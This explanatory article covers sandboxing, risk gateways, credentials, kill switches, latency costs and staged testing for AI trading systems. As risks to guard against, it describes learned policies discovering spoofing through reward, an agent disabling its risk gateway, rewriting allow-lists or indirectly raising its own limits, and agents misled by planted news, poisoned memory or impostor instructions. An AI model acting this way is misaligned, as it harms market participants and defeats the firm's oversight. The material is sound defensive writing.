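# Sandboxing, containment and kill switches for AI in financial markets

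## How AI is used in trading and what can be stopped

Sandboxing, containment and kill switches are safeguards for AI systems that trade shares, bonds, currencies and other financial instruments, or help people trade them. Containment covers all the measures that limit what such a system can reach and how much harm it can do. One of these is the sandbox, an environment in which the system runs without access to live markets, live accounts or other production systems. A kill switch immediately stops new orders and cancels pending ones. All of these protect against a program that trades wrongly, which can lose its owner a great deal of money in minutes and move prices for everyone else.

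Firms automated most trading long before the present wave of AI, so AI is being added to systems that are already automated. In algorithmic trading, a computer determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or size. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception nowadays.

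### The path of an order

Take a firm that trades shares with its own money. Its computers receive market data from a trading venue, which is an exchange or other platform that matches buy and sell orders. The core of that data is the order book, the venue's list of resting orders, which it has accepted but not yet executed or cancelled. Suppose the highest price anyone will pay for a share is €20.00, and the cheapest offer is 300 shares at €20.02. The two-cent gap is the spread. Many of the orders on both sides come from market makers, firms that quote a buying and a selling price at the same time. They earn the difference but risk losing money if the price moves against the position they have built up.

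A forecasting model uses the order book, and perhaps the news, to predict that the price will probably rise by three cents in the next few seconds. Trading logic turns this forecast into a decision to buy 1,000 shares at no more than €20.02. The order then goes to the risk gateway, which is separate from the trading model. Every order must pass through the gateway, which can refuse it. The gateway compares the order with fixed limits on its size, its price and the firm's total position. A check applied before the order reaches the venue is called a pre-trade control.

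This order passes, and the venue immediately matches 300 shares against the waiting offer. Nobody else is selling at €20.02, so the other 700 join the book as a resting order. The firm now owns 300 shares and is committed to buying 700 more from anyone who will sell at that price.

The 300 shares then go to clearing. A clearing house, known as a central counterparty, stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade, so neither side depends on the other's solvency. Settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, usually follows one or two business days later.

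High-speed trading firms respond to market data by sending orders to a venue within millionths of a second. They care about latency, the delay between an event and the system's response, because a short-lived forecast is worth most to whoever acts on it first, and because a market maker with out-of-date quotes loses money to faster rivals. Speed also makes it harder for people to intervene in time, since a program that sends 200 orders a second sends 2,000 while a supervisor spends ten seconds looking at an alarm.

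### Three uses of AI along that path

In the most common arrangement, a learned model supplies a signal and conventional code uses it to trade. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body for wholesale markets, gives the example of an algorithm that spreads a large order over time to obtain roughly the volume-weighted average price. AI models forecast prices and volumes, and ordinary rules split the order, schedule the pieces and send them. If the volume forecast is far too high, the algorithm buys too much too early and drives up the price its owner pays, but it cannot trade another share or exceed the total that its rules permit. The error is also easy to measure afterwards by comparing the forecast with the actual volume, even if nobody can explain how the model produced the forecast.

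A signal model can still fall under the rules for algorithmic trading. According to ESMA, the rules don't cover a tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic either. Trading counts as algorithmic once a computer sets any parameter of the order other than its routing, even if a person approves each order before it is sent.

A learned policy goes further and sets the orders itself. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the program learns by trial and error, shifting towards actions that raise a numerical reward such as profit or low trading costs. FMSB describes a hypothetical case in which two dealers independently use such policies to make markets in the bonds of mid-sized companies. Both policies may respond to the same event by withdrawing their quotes at the same time, causing a sharp jump in price. One of them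 may treat a price move caused by its own orders as a new signal and trade more aggressively. It may also learn, without anyone programming it to, that it can improve its chances of a trade by spoofing, a form of market manipulation that involves placing large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancelling them.

FMSB maintains that these dangers are of the same kind as those of any highly automated strategy. That is fair, since people and ordinary algorithms have done all of these things. But FMSB also concedes that so much autonomy would make it harder to decide how to test the system and whether its controls are reasonably designed, and anyone building the controls has to answer both questions.

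Of the AI systems used in trading, trading agents can take the widest range of actions. A trading agent plans and carries out several steps by itself, such as reading data, calling tools and placing orders. In current examples, a large language model plans these steps from instructions in ordinary sentences. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* describes an agent used by Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old private investor. It searches options data for big, aggressive trades, scores them, checks the best one against a list of criteria and buys. Such an agent can misprice a trade, like any other program. It can also misread the instruction, pick the wrong instrument, send an order twice because it failed to register the first, or use a tool its owner forgot to remove.

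### How far each use had spread by late 2026

Surveys report high use of "agentic AI", but the figures are easy to misread. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 52% of financial firms reported at least piloting agentic AI, with 29% piloting it and 23% further along. The 52% is not evidence about AI placing orders, because the question covered the whole firm, and an agent that writes software or answers customers counts as much as one that trades. For AI of every kind, 273 firms reported using or piloting it in process automation, against 106 in trading and portfolio intelligence, which includes analysis that never leads to an order. The 352 firms in the sample, more than half of them fintechs, volunteered between October 2025 and January 2026 and rated themselves.

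The best source on how firms use AI in trading is probably FMSB's review, which drew on discussions with practitioners in its member firms. They most often cited AI as an input to larger trading systems. Some firms also use it in the logic that picks venues or splits large orders, and in many cases they have done so at scale since before the recent advances in AI. FMSB found no market-facing system operating with full autonomy, and understood that nobody was using generative AI directly in trading. However, the review gives no counts and describes practice among FMSB's own members.

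Other accounts from 2026 agree, but they add only limited evidence. *AI in Capital Markets* (AFM, 2026), from the Dutch markets regulator, describes fully autonomous trading by agents as "not widespread". It describes machine learning as widespread in algorithmic trading, based on the regulator's own 2023 study. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and that this "could change quickly". Her evidence for current use is the FMSB review, so the speech is not a separate finding. In November, traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They know the business well, but they also have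 a stake in the answer.

Private investors have adopted language-model agents sooner than wholesale firms. The brokerage Moomoo has offered agentic trading since April 2026, and its US chief executive told the Hindustan Times that agents could execute about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. He has a commercial interest in that forecast, since Moomoo sells the service. But agents are already placing orders with real money in retail accounts, so "not yet" applies only to wholesale markets.

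Evidence is thinnest on learned policies. The AFM describes AI-driven systems that decide where, when and how to execute an order and says their role is growing, but no public source gives the number of firms that let a learned policy set orders.

### The kinds of failure

Six kinds of failure recur in this subject, and where each one starts affects which safeguard might catch it.

- A software fault is an error in the code or its installation. It needs no AI at all, as the US broker Knight Capital found in 2012 when one cost it hundreds of millions of dollars.
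- Bad data means that the program works as built on inputs that are wrong, late or missing. In April 2025 a false post about a pause in US tariffs, from an account with some 1,100 followers, was followed within minutes by a swing in the S&P 500 share index from 4.7% down to 3.4% up. The AFM blames trading models that took in the rumour, but offers no measure of how much of the move came from machines and how much from people.
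- Drift after retraining is a gradual or sudden change in a model's behaviour when developers update it on new data. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after any retraining, and warns that a run of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Behaviour can also shift while the code stays the same, because the market has changed around it.
- Harmful behaviour learned from reward, such as the spoofing above, arises when the reward measures something narrower than what the designer intended. The textbook case is an agent in a boat-racing game that ignored the finish line and circled to collect bonus points. The AFM cautions that writing integrity rules into the objective may not remove the behaviour, and that later training can weaken the rules.
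- Manipulated input is bad data with an author. Somebody plants false content in sources that the model reads, or tampers with what an agent has stored in memory, and in the second case the damage persists from one task to the next.
- Action outside authority means that the system does something its owner never permitted, such as trading in another account. Agents have already accepted instructions from people who only pretended to be entitled to give them, as the AFM notes.

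The categories overlap. A false headline may be a mistake or an attack, and the trading firm can't tell which for the first few minutes.

### Preventing, limiting, stopping and recovering

Suppose a fault turns an order for 1,000 shares into an attempt to buy 100,000. The firm can prevent this by finding the fault in a sandbox or by never giving the program a route to the venue. Because some faults will still get through, the firm can also limit the size of the errors they cause. If the gateway rejects any order above 5,000 shares, the large order fails, but twenty orders of 5,000 would pass unless the gateway also limits the total position.

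Once a fault has begun to do harm, stopping the program prevents new orders from adding to the loss, but the firm still holds the shares it has already bought. The usual tool is a kill switch within one firm, though Breeden has raised the idea of one for a whole market. During recovery, the firm finds out what it owns, sells what it did not mean to buy, keeps essential work going by other means and decides when the program may run again.

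Unlike the other three, limits work even when nobody has understood the fault. According to FMSB, price, size and position limits sit outside the AI layer and act before any model output reaches the market. A limit of 5,000 shares holds whether the fault is a typing error or a policy that nobody can interpret. But a limit catches only what it measures, so a spoofing strategy made up of small, correctly priced orders would pass every check just described.

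### Why switching off the program is not enough

A trading program's commitments on systems that other people run remain in force after the program stops. If it has bought 300 shares of a 1,000-share order and the other 700 are still resting, the operator still holds the 300 shares after a shutdown, and the rest of the order can still be filled.

| Where the order stands | If only the program stops | What the firm can still do |
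|---|---|---|
| Decision made, nothing sent | The order never leaves | Nothing more is needed |
| Message on its way to the venue | It arrives and takes effect | Cancel on arrival, unless it trades first |
| 700 shares resting in the book | They stay until they trade, expire or someone cancels them | Cancel them |
| 300 shares bought | Clearing and settlement go ahead | Sell them at whatever the price now is |

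The 700 shares still on order are the riskier part. The program would have cancelled or repriced the order when bad news came. Now that it is no longer running, the order stays at €20.02, and the people most eager to sell to it are those who have just learned that the share is worth less. The order may also trade before a cancellation reaches the venue, so the firm cannot assume that it owns only 300 shares until the venue confirms what happened to the rest.

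Stopping a trading program can itself do damage. Many strategies buy in one market and sell in another at almost the same moment, so that the two positions offset each other. If a kill switch is triggered between the two trades, the firm is left with a one-sided bet that the program, faulty or not, was about to offset. Stopping a market maker's program also removes its quotes from the market, perhaps when other traders most need a buyer. The operator of a trading agent also has to find out what the agent started elsewhere, because orders placed through a second broker and tasks scheduled for the next morning do not end with the session that created them.

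## Separating the AI from order entry, and the cost in speed

An operator has much less to clean up after a shutdown if the AI never had a connection to a trading venue. Operators usually prevent that connection by putting other software between the model and the venue. The damage a faulty model can still do and the delay the software adds both depend on which decisions are left to the model. The delay matters a great deal to some strategies and hardly at all to others.

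### Three ways to connect a model to the market

In the simplest design, the model writes orders directly, as a learned policy does, and only the risk gateway's fixed limits restrain it. If the model is faulty, or an outsider controls it, it can do anything those limits permit, such as buy the wrong share, trade back and forth at a loss, or place and cancel small orders that mislead other traders. If it also holds the login for the venue, it can bypass the gateway.

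Direct control is also slow, because every order waits for the model to finish its calculation. *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* (2022), a study of deep-learning forecasts, allows a couple of hundred microseconds (millionths of a second) between receiving market data and sending an order when using such models. It cites manufacturers' figures of a couple of microseconds for simple decisions on specialised hardware.

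Another design keeps the model out of the order path and lets it adjust a few settings of simple, fast code. Suppose a market maker's code quotes a €20 share, and once a second a model sets three numbers: a spread between 2 and 10 cents, a size between 100 and 1,000 shares, and a shift of both quotes by up to 2 cents. The code ignores any value outside those ranges. A faulty model can still choose the narrowest spread and the largest size just as bad news arrives. It can also choose the widest spread, so that the firm practically stops quoting.

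The operator can work out some of the worst cases in advance. If the code never holds more than 5,000 shares, a 2% fall in the price costs at most €2,000. But that cap doesn't limit repeated small losses. A model that shifts the quotes the wrong way and loses one cent on 1,000 shares every second loses €36,000 in an hour without building up a large position, so the firm also needs a cap on losses.

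Bounded settings add almost no delay, since the code reads the latest values from memory and carries on, but those values may be a second old. If the model stops, the code will keep trading on the model's last settings unless they expire. A sensible rule might be for the code to return to the widest spread and the smallest size after three seconds without an update.

In the approval design, the model proposes a complete order and a separate process, which may be a set of rules, another model or a person, accepts or rejects it. This process can check more than the gateway does, such as whether the client's instruction calls for trading this share at all. A faulty model can still choose among orders that look acceptable, time its proposals, and send so many that a person stops reading them carefully. The approver needs independent copies of the instruction and the market data, because relying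 on the model's account of them would leave very little checked.

Automated rules may approve an order in microseconds, while a person may need a minute. The price can move in the meantime, so the approval should cover one exact order and expire quickly.

For a strategy that competes on speed, bounded settings are usually the best choice because they restrict the model more than direct control does and add less delay. They only suit tasks in which a few numbers can express every sensible response. The choices of an agent that picks investments from a written instruction can't be expressed this way, so approval fits it better. Direct control is the hardest to justify because it gives the model the most freedom and delays every order until the slowest component has finished. In return, the firm gets the chance that the model will find responses no programmer thought of.

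### The barriers between the model and the venue

None of these designs works if the model can reach the venue by another route. For example, an agent that researches shares and proposes trades might try to buy 100,000 shares in an obscure company because of a planted news article.

The operator can begin by running the agent and the risk gateway as separate processes, so the operating system keeps each out of the other's memory. If the agent crashes or corrupts its own data, the gateway keeps running. This separation is weak when both run under the same user account or the agent has administrator rights, because the agent can then shut down the gateway or change its files.

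Containers and virtual machines separate programs more thoroughly. A container gives a program its own files and network settings but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel can expose every program there. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is separated from other virtual machines by software called a hypervisor. In both cases the programs still compete for the same hardware, and a busy model can slow the gateway when it has the most to check. Running the model on a separate computer avoids that, but every order then has to cross a network.

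From its own machine, the agent might still contact the venue or a second broker directly. A firewall can prevent this by forwarding traffic only to addresses on an allow-list, such as those of the data supplier and the gateway. The firewall has to run outside the agent's machine, since an agent with enough rights could otherwise rewrite the list. An allow-list also fails when an approved service can do more than the operator intended. For example, if the agent may call a general automation service that holds a brokerage login, the agent can trade through that service without contacting the broker directly.

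Credentials determine what the agent can do at the addresses it reaches. A key that covers only one account and a short list of shares, with no right to withdraw money, cannot be used to buy shares in the obscure company. Some connections also have their own limits. According to the *Quick Reference* in the Deutsche Börse HFT Exchange Knowledge Base, a page on a third-party site about the German exchange's T7 trading system, one type of session accepts at most 50 transactions a second, whoever is using it.

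Credentials tend to fail because someone takes a convenient shortcut: they issue one key for the whole desk, copy it into a file that the agent can read, and never replace it. To write narrower permissions, a firm must know which algorithm trades what, and on whose authority. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money, suggests that most have much of this information. Many kept detailed inventories of each algorithm's owner, approved operators and markets, but some inventories left out the approved operators.

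The agent needs to read prices, positions and news, but not change them. Read-only access prevents it from altering the price history to make its purchase look sensible, but does not protect it from false content such as the planted article. The gateway therefore needs its own source of prices. If it checks orders against a reference price supplied by the agent, an error in that price can lead the agent to place a bad order and the gateway to approve it.

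The agent should also be unable to change its own limits. ESMA does not want traders to override a hard block (a limit that stops an order outright) without a thorough review, and it expects risk and compliance staff to take part in any change. The same ought to apply to an AI system. But ESMA also considers it good practice to update limits during the day according to the measured effect of the firm's orders on the market. If the AI supplies that measurement, it can in effect raise its own limit without editing the file that holds it. An agent that writes software may also be able to change its limits indirectly, through the code from which the firm builds the gateway.

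Logs need similar protection because investigators will rely on them after a fault. The agent's own log contains only what the agent wrote, so the gateway should keep a separate record of every order it received, refused or sent, stored where the agent cannot delete anything.

This leaves the risk gateway as the only route to the venue, so an order that the gateway blocks for breaking a limit cannot get there another way. Many of the firms in the FCA review work like this. They run checks on an internal server, and an order that fails the checks cannot leave it. The arrangement fails if somebody forgets to close an old test connection or saves a password on a manual trading terminal.

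ESMA is less strict than this about where the checks run. It allows a market maker to build them into the code of its quoting algorithm, and recommends hard-coding the limits within an algorithm where possible. Hard-coding is reasonable for code that people write and review, since nobody can raise a limit in a hurry. It is much less suitable for a learned policy or a code-writing agent, because the fault that produces the bad order may also disable the check.

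ESMA is stricter with brokers that give clients direct access to a venue. The broker's checks must be separate from the client's, and only the broker may set or change them. A firm that runs its own AI would benefit from treating the AI like such a client.

Making the gateway the only route to the market also makes it a single point of failure. When it fails, the firm can neither send nor cancel orders. A gateway that works 99.9% of the time would leave the firm unable to cancel its resting orders for about two hours a year, assuming 252 trading days of eight and a half hours. A second gateway helps, provided that both count the firm's combined position against the same limits. The firm also needs an emergency way to cancel orders that doesn't depend on either gateway.

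### How much delay the barriers add

The closest thing to a measurement of the delay from separation comes from passing data between two threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run on different processor cores. In *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, Maciejewski (2026) timed his own high-speed trading software in live use. When the thread that received the market data also updated the order book, the update took about one microsecond. When it handed the data to another thread first, the same work took about seven. The hand-off therefore added about six microseconds within a single program on a single machine.

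Other published figures cover longer stretches of the path and were measured between different points on different systems, so they are useful for estimating orders of magnitude but not for ranking the systems.

| Stretch of the path | Delay | Source and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Data in to order book updated, one thread | About 1 µs, median | Maciejewski, own software in live use |
| The same, with a hand-off to another thread | About 7 µs | Maciejewski, packets with one message |
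| Data in to order out, specialised hardware | A couple of µs | Vendor figures for simple decisions, cited in *The Short-Term Predictability of Returns in Order Book Markets* |
| Data in to order out, deep-learning model | A couple of hundred µs | Allowance in the same study, based on earlier research |
| Order latency on the T7 system | Under 55 µs, median | Deutsche Börse HFT Exchange Knowledge Base, a third-party site |

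None of these figures measures the order check alone. In software, comparing an order with a handful of limits in memory takes a processor little work, and probably less time than getting the order to the gateway. For hardware, the vendor figures give a rough maximum. The hardware is usually a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits developers can reconfigure. *FinHardBench* (2026), a test of how well language models design such circuits, lists the usual stages of the path and puts the risk check just before the order goes out. If a vendor's couple of microseconds covers all those stages, the check takes only part of that time. A buyer should ask whether the figure covers them all and whether the check was on during the test. Adding checks to a chip also creates a risk that the circuit will work in simulation but fail in use because signals take too long to cross it.

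Containers and virtual machines slow a program in different ways. Code in a container runs directly on the host's kernel, so its calculations take about as long as they would outside. Most of the added delay comes from sending messages over a virtual network, and the operator can often avoid this by giving the container direct access to a network card. A virtual machine loses time whenever the hypervisor has to handle an operation for it, and the hypervisor may also pause it to run another one.

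Such pauses hardly affect the median delay, so an operator has to look at the slowest orders too. The operator can test this in practice by recording, on one clock, when each order enters and leaves the gateway, and comparing a plain process, a container and a virtual machine on the same busy day's data.

On busy days, short delays can also pile up. The CME, the Chicago exchange group whose data Maciejewski studied, sends at most one packet of market data about every 7.5 microseconds. Software that handles each packet faster than that never falls behind, but slower software does when the market is busy. In simulations using the real arrival times of packets, Maciejewski found that a task that normally takes 16 microseconds took about 32 at the 99th percentile, meaning that one packet in a hundred took longer. At the same percentile, a 32-microsecond task took between four and five times its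 normal length.

Splitting the longer tasks across several threads removed most of that extra waiting, contrary to the common advice in high-speed trading to keep everything on one thread. If the work per packet takes less than 7.5 microseconds, handing it to a separate thread only adds delay. If the work takes longer, the hand-off can save more time in a burst than it adds on an ordinary packet. Maciejewski tested market-data processing rather than order checks, used one exchange's feed, and cannot share the recorded data. A firm should therefore look for the threshold on its own system.

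The comparison also shows that a large model is poorly suited to a fast path. While a deep-learning system spends 200 microseconds on one decision, up to 26 more packets can arrive at the CME's maximum rate, so the decision may be based on outdated market data. Simple code whose settings a model adjusts can respond to every packet.

### Why microseconds are worth money

The best evidence on the value of speed comes from *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021), which studies races between firms responding to the same public news. For example, if the price of a US share-index future jumps in Chicago, offers in London that were fair a moment ago become too cheap. Fast firms rush to buy them, and the firms that posted them rush to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the firm whose message arrives first gets the profit or avoids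 the loss, even if every firm saw the news at the same time.

Ordinary market data shows only the winner of a race, because a failed attempt to buy or cancel leaves the order book unchanged. Aquilina and colleagues had the full message traffic, including failed attempts. The London Stock Exchange supplied it at the request of the FCA, where two of the three researchers worked. The data covered the 350 largest UK-listed shares on 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and contained about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock timestamped each message at the outer edge of the exchange's network, beyond which a firm's own speed no longer matters.

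Aquilina and colleagues counted an event as a race if at least two participants sent messages for the same share at the same price and on the same side of the book, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the later sender could not have been responding to the earlier one. To set that window, they added the exchange's actual response time to the fastest reaction they could find, 29 microseconds, and capped the total at 500 microseconds. In a typical large share, random arrivals would bring two relevant messages within 500 microseconds of each other three or four times a day, but they found 537 races a day.

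The gap between the first success and the first failure in a race was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median was 46. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after a losing one, and won because of small random differences in processing inside the exchange. Races took up less than a tenth of a second of the average day in each large share, but accounted for about 22% of the value traded in those shares. Six firms won 82% of the races.

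The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races together were worth about £60 million a year in the UK and roughly $5 billion a year in share trading worldwide. The global figure is much less certain than the London measurements because it assumes that race profits relate to trading volume and volatility elsewhere as they did in London. It also ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion as the maximum time between messages that count as a race varies from 50 microseconds to 3 milliseconds.

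The money won in races comes largely from slower firms. Participants outside the top six had posted 58% of the orders that others picked off in races. A market maker that never tries to win a race can therefore still lose money if its gateway is slow, because its cancellations arrive too late. Since a cancellation normally reduces the firm's risk, the gateway can pass it with fewer checks than a new order and should never make it wait behind a queue of new orders.

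Later figures suggest that reactions have become faster, though none comes from a repeat of the London study. *Chapter 8* of the same third-party guide to T7 gives the shortest reaction time there as 2.8 microseconds, citing a March 2025 presentation. The most comparable London figure, from 2015, is 17 microseconds, the shortest time in which a firm responded to a message about its own order. The exchanges differ in their networks and in the feed that firms respond to, so only part of the gap reflects progress.

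Cryptocurrency trading shows a similar trend at slower speeds. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) examined arbitrage made up of two trades in quick succession. On the exchange Binance, the typical gap between the two trades fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10 over the period studied. The paper hypothesizes that stronger competition caused the drop.

### A budget for a fast strategy and for a slow agent

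A latency budget adds up the time each step takes between an event and the resulting order. In the fast strategy below, simple code trades within bounds that a model adjusts in the background. The times for the order-book update and the hand-off come from Maciejewski, and the other times are assumptions.

| Step | Checks in the same thread | Gateway in a separate thread |
|---|---|---|
| Update the order book | 1 µs | 1 µs |
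| Apply the trading rule and build the order | 1 µs | 1 µs |
| Hand the order to the gateway | none | 6 µs |
| Check the order | 1 µs | 1 µs |
| Send it | 1 µs | 1 µs |
| Total inside the firm | 4 µs | 10 µs |

How much those six extra microseconds matter depends on how often they would have changed the winner, which can be estimated from the distribution of winning leads in the London data. Their size relative to the 55 or so microseconds that an order may spend at the exchange is irrelevant, because every competitor's order spends that time there too.

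Let *F*(*d*) be the share of races in which the winner's lead was shorter than *d*. *F*(0) is 4%, the share of races that the later message won. If a firm adds a delay *d* and its rivals do not, it loses roughly *W* × (*F*(*d*) − *F*(0)) a year, where *W* is what it now earns from races each year. For a firm with a fifth of the UK prize, *W* is £12 million.

| Added delay | Races with a shorter lead | Income lost per year |
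|---|---|---|
| 3.8 µs | 10% | £0.7 million |
| 12.7 µs | 25% | £2.5 million |
| 45.6 µs | 50% | £5.5 million |
| 202 µs | 90% | £10.3 million |

The leads come from Aquilina and colleagues. The losses are a simple calculation, assuming that close races are worth as much as others and that a rival wins every race the firm loses. A six-microsecond delay falls between the first two rows and would cost about £1.2 million a year. If leads have shrunk since 2015, the same delay would cost more today.

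At £1.2 million a year, the separate gateway pays for itself if it prevents a £300 million loss, roughly the size of Knight Capital's, more than once every 250 years. A firm that earned a fifth of the estimated worldwide profits from races would make $1 billion a year and, on the same percentages, give up about $100 million of it. To justify that, the gateway would have to prevent a loss like Knight Capital's every few years. Such a firm has good reason to put its checks in hardware, where it may be able to keep them separate from the trading code with far less delay.

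By the same calculation, a strategy with a deep-learning model in the path of its orders, running 200 microseconds behind the leaders, already loses about nine in ten of these races. It has to earn its money from forecasts that stay useful for longer, and six more microseconds should make little difference to those. Some strategies still lose money gradually as delay grows, even outside outright races. *C++ Design Patterns for Low-latency Applications Including High-frequency Trading* (2023) reports an earlier study of one strategy in a German share, in which 1% more latency was associated with a 0.9% higher likelihood of an unfavourable change in the order book before the order arrived.

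A trading agent that uses a language model can take seconds to place an order, so these barriers add little to its delay. Suppose it spends half a second collecting data and makes three calls to the model at two seconds each, and the order then takes 20 milliseconds to reach the venue through a broker. A virtual machine, a firewall, a rule-based approver on another computer and a gateway might together add two milliseconds, which is a generous estimate. That is about 0.03% of the total of about 6.5 seconds. These figures are assumptions, but they would have to be far off to change the result.

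It is possible to put a rough price on the waiting as well. If a share's annual volatility is *σ* and a year has *T* seconds of trading, the price typically moves by about *σ*√(*t*/*T*) in *t* seconds. With volatility of 25% and the trading hours used above, an order for €20,000 of shares is exposed to the following typical moves, up or down:

- during the two milliseconds of automatic checks, about 8 cents on the whole order
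- during the 6.5 seconds of the agent's work, about €4.60
- during a 30-second wait for a person's approval, about €10

While an order waits, the price is as likely to move in the investor's favor as against it, unless others are trading on the same news, which makes waiting more likely to hurt. For an agent like this, speed is not a reason to omit any of the automatic barriers in this section. Only the person's approval adds a noticeable delay, and a firm can reserve it for large or unusual orders.

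### Why a rule for all firms changes the calculation

The losses in the table assume that one firm slows down and its rivals do not. If every firm added the same six microseconds, almost every race would have the same winner as before. In an invented example, two equally fast firms share a daily prize of £18,500, and each can add a check or leave it out. If only one leaves it out, that firm wins 60% of the prize. Trading without the check costs a firm an average of £1,000 a day in faults. Each cell gives the daily result for firm A, then firm B.

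| | B checks | B does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **A checks** | £9,250, £9,250 | £7,400, £10,100 |
| **A does not check** | £10,100, £7,400 | £8,250, £8,250 |

Each firm earns more by leaving the check out, whatever the other does, so both leave it out and make £1,000 a day less than if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race for speed in the same terms: each firm has to invest in speed or have faster traders profit from its out-of-date quotes, so all of them invest and none gains a lasting lead. A binding rule stops either firm from leaving the check out, so both earn more. The case for a rule is stronger if a fault also harms other traders, because a firm deciding for itself will not count that harm.

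In the EU, Article 15 of RTS 6, the technical standard for investment firms, requires pre-trade controls on order entry. ESMA reads this as covering every order an algorithmic trading firm sends to a venue, whatever its size, including market makers' quotes. Firms may not rely on the venue's checks alone. An EU firm therefore cannot lawfully skip these controls to save a few microseconds.

Even with the rule, checking can put a firm at a speed disadvantage. The rule requires certain checks but does not set how long they take, so firms still compete to perform them faster, and those that can afford specialised hardware have an advantage. A firm that also gives its learned policy a separate machine or a second approver, while its rivals do only the legal minimum, bears the extra delay alone. This is a weakness for AI in particular, because the firms with the least predictable models have the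 most reason to exceed the minimum and the most to lose by doing so.

Checks at the venue apply more equally to all firms. Aquilina and colleagues note that an exchange's gateways perform risk checks on incoming messages, and every firm's orders pass through them. But a venue lacks information about what a firm holds elsewhere or what its client asked for, so its checks cannot replace the firm's own.

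Changing how venues match orders would go further. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval and then matches them all at once, so arriving a few microseconds earlier within the interval brings no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs that eliminate these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The delay from checking orders would also matter much less to firms. With auctions every tenth of a second, a 50-microsecond check would affect only orders sent in the last 50 microseconds before the deadline, which is 0.05% of the interval.

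## Testing away from the live market and releasing in stages

A risk gateway limits the harm a faulty model can do, but a firm still has to find out whether a new model is ready to trade. The firm tests the model in a sandbox, then lets it trade in small amounts. The cheapest tests come first, so most faults turn up before they can cost money.

RTS 6, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), also sets the EU's rules for this work. The UK kept the same articles on testing when it left the EU. Article 5 requires firms to set out their testing methods before they deploy an algorithm. The methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that the firm can switch it off when necessary. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment.

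| Step | What the firm can learn | Articles of RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test with the venue | Whether the system handles the venue's messages correctly | 6 |
| Replay of past data | What the model does on real past days | 5 and 7 |
| Simulation with reacting participants | How the market might respond to the model's orders | 5 and 7 |
| Stress test | Whether systems and controls cope with twice the recent peak | 10 |
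| Small live pilot | Whether the test results hold with real money | 8 |
| Gradual increase | How the results change with size | 8 and 11 |

The order in the table is common sense rather than law. RTS 6 requires the stress test every year but does not mention replay or simulation, which are ways of meeting the general requirements of Article 5. A firm with a new AI system would be unwise to wait for the yearly stress test.

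Article 7 requires firms to test in an environment separate from production and used only for development and testing. It defines production to include order routing, market data, databases, risk controls and post-trade systems. A test program that writes imaginary trades into the live position database therefore breaks the rule, even if it cannot send orders. The gateway might then refuse real orders because the database lists shares the firm does not own. Firms may use a test environment run by a venue or vendor, but they remain fully responsible for the testing.

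### Checking the connection to the venue

In a conformance test, the firm connects to the venue's test system and sends orders whose correct outcome it already knows. For the 1,000-share order described earlier, it would check that its own records show 300 shares bought and 700 resting, and that cancelling the order removes only those 700. Article 6 requires this test when a firm first joins a venue, after a material change to the venue's systems, and before the firm deploys or materially updates an algorithm.

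A trading agent needs extra tests here, because a language model may word the same request differently each time. It's safer to have the agent fill in a fixed order form, which ordinary code then turns into a message for the venue. The firm can test that code thoroughly. But a conformance test only covers messages, so a system can pass it and still decide to buy the wrong share.

### Why replaying past data misleads

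Software replays a past trading day by feeding the recorded orders into a copy of the venue's matching system at their original times. The model's orders can trade against the recorded ones, but the other traders' orders don't change in response to what the model does.

Suppose sellers offered 300 shares at €20.02 on 20 occasions during a recorded hour. A learned policy buys all 6,000 shares and later sells them for three cents a share more than it paid. The replay shows a profit of €180. In a live market, sellers would probably have noticed the steady buying and raised their prices. If the policy had paid an average of two cents more a share and sold at the same price, its profit would have been €60. At four cents more, it would have lost €60.

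This error is worse for a learned policy than for a fixed rule. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that a strategy trained on replay may learn to exploit conditions that would not exist if the market responded. Training favours trades that earn a high reward, including those that look cheap only because nobody reacts to them. The policy can therefore concentrate on the trades that the replay gets most wrong.

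Replay also hides some kinds of manipulation. Spoofing, for example, works by changing what other traders do, but the traders in a recording can't react. A policy trained on replay gains nothing from spoofing, so it will probably show no sign of it in the test. If the policy keeps learning after release, it may discover spoofing in the live market.

Recent studies that rely on replay acknowledge the problem. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests an algorithm on a US share-index future and adds the algorithm's trades to the day's volume, although in reality some of them would have displaced other people's trades. The paper considers this a mild assumption when the algorithm accounts for 4.5% of trading and a strained one at 6.9%. Those figures come from a single, heavily traded product, so they are not safe limits for other markets. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency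 Order Execution* (2026) explains that replay through a matching system can capture an order's direct effect on the order book, but not how other traders adjust their quotes afterwards.

Language models add another problem, because their training data may include accounts of the day used in the test. An agent tested on the tariff rumour of April 2025 may have been trained on reports that the rumour was false. A fair test can use only days after the training data ends, and there may be only a few months of them.

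### Simulated markets that respond

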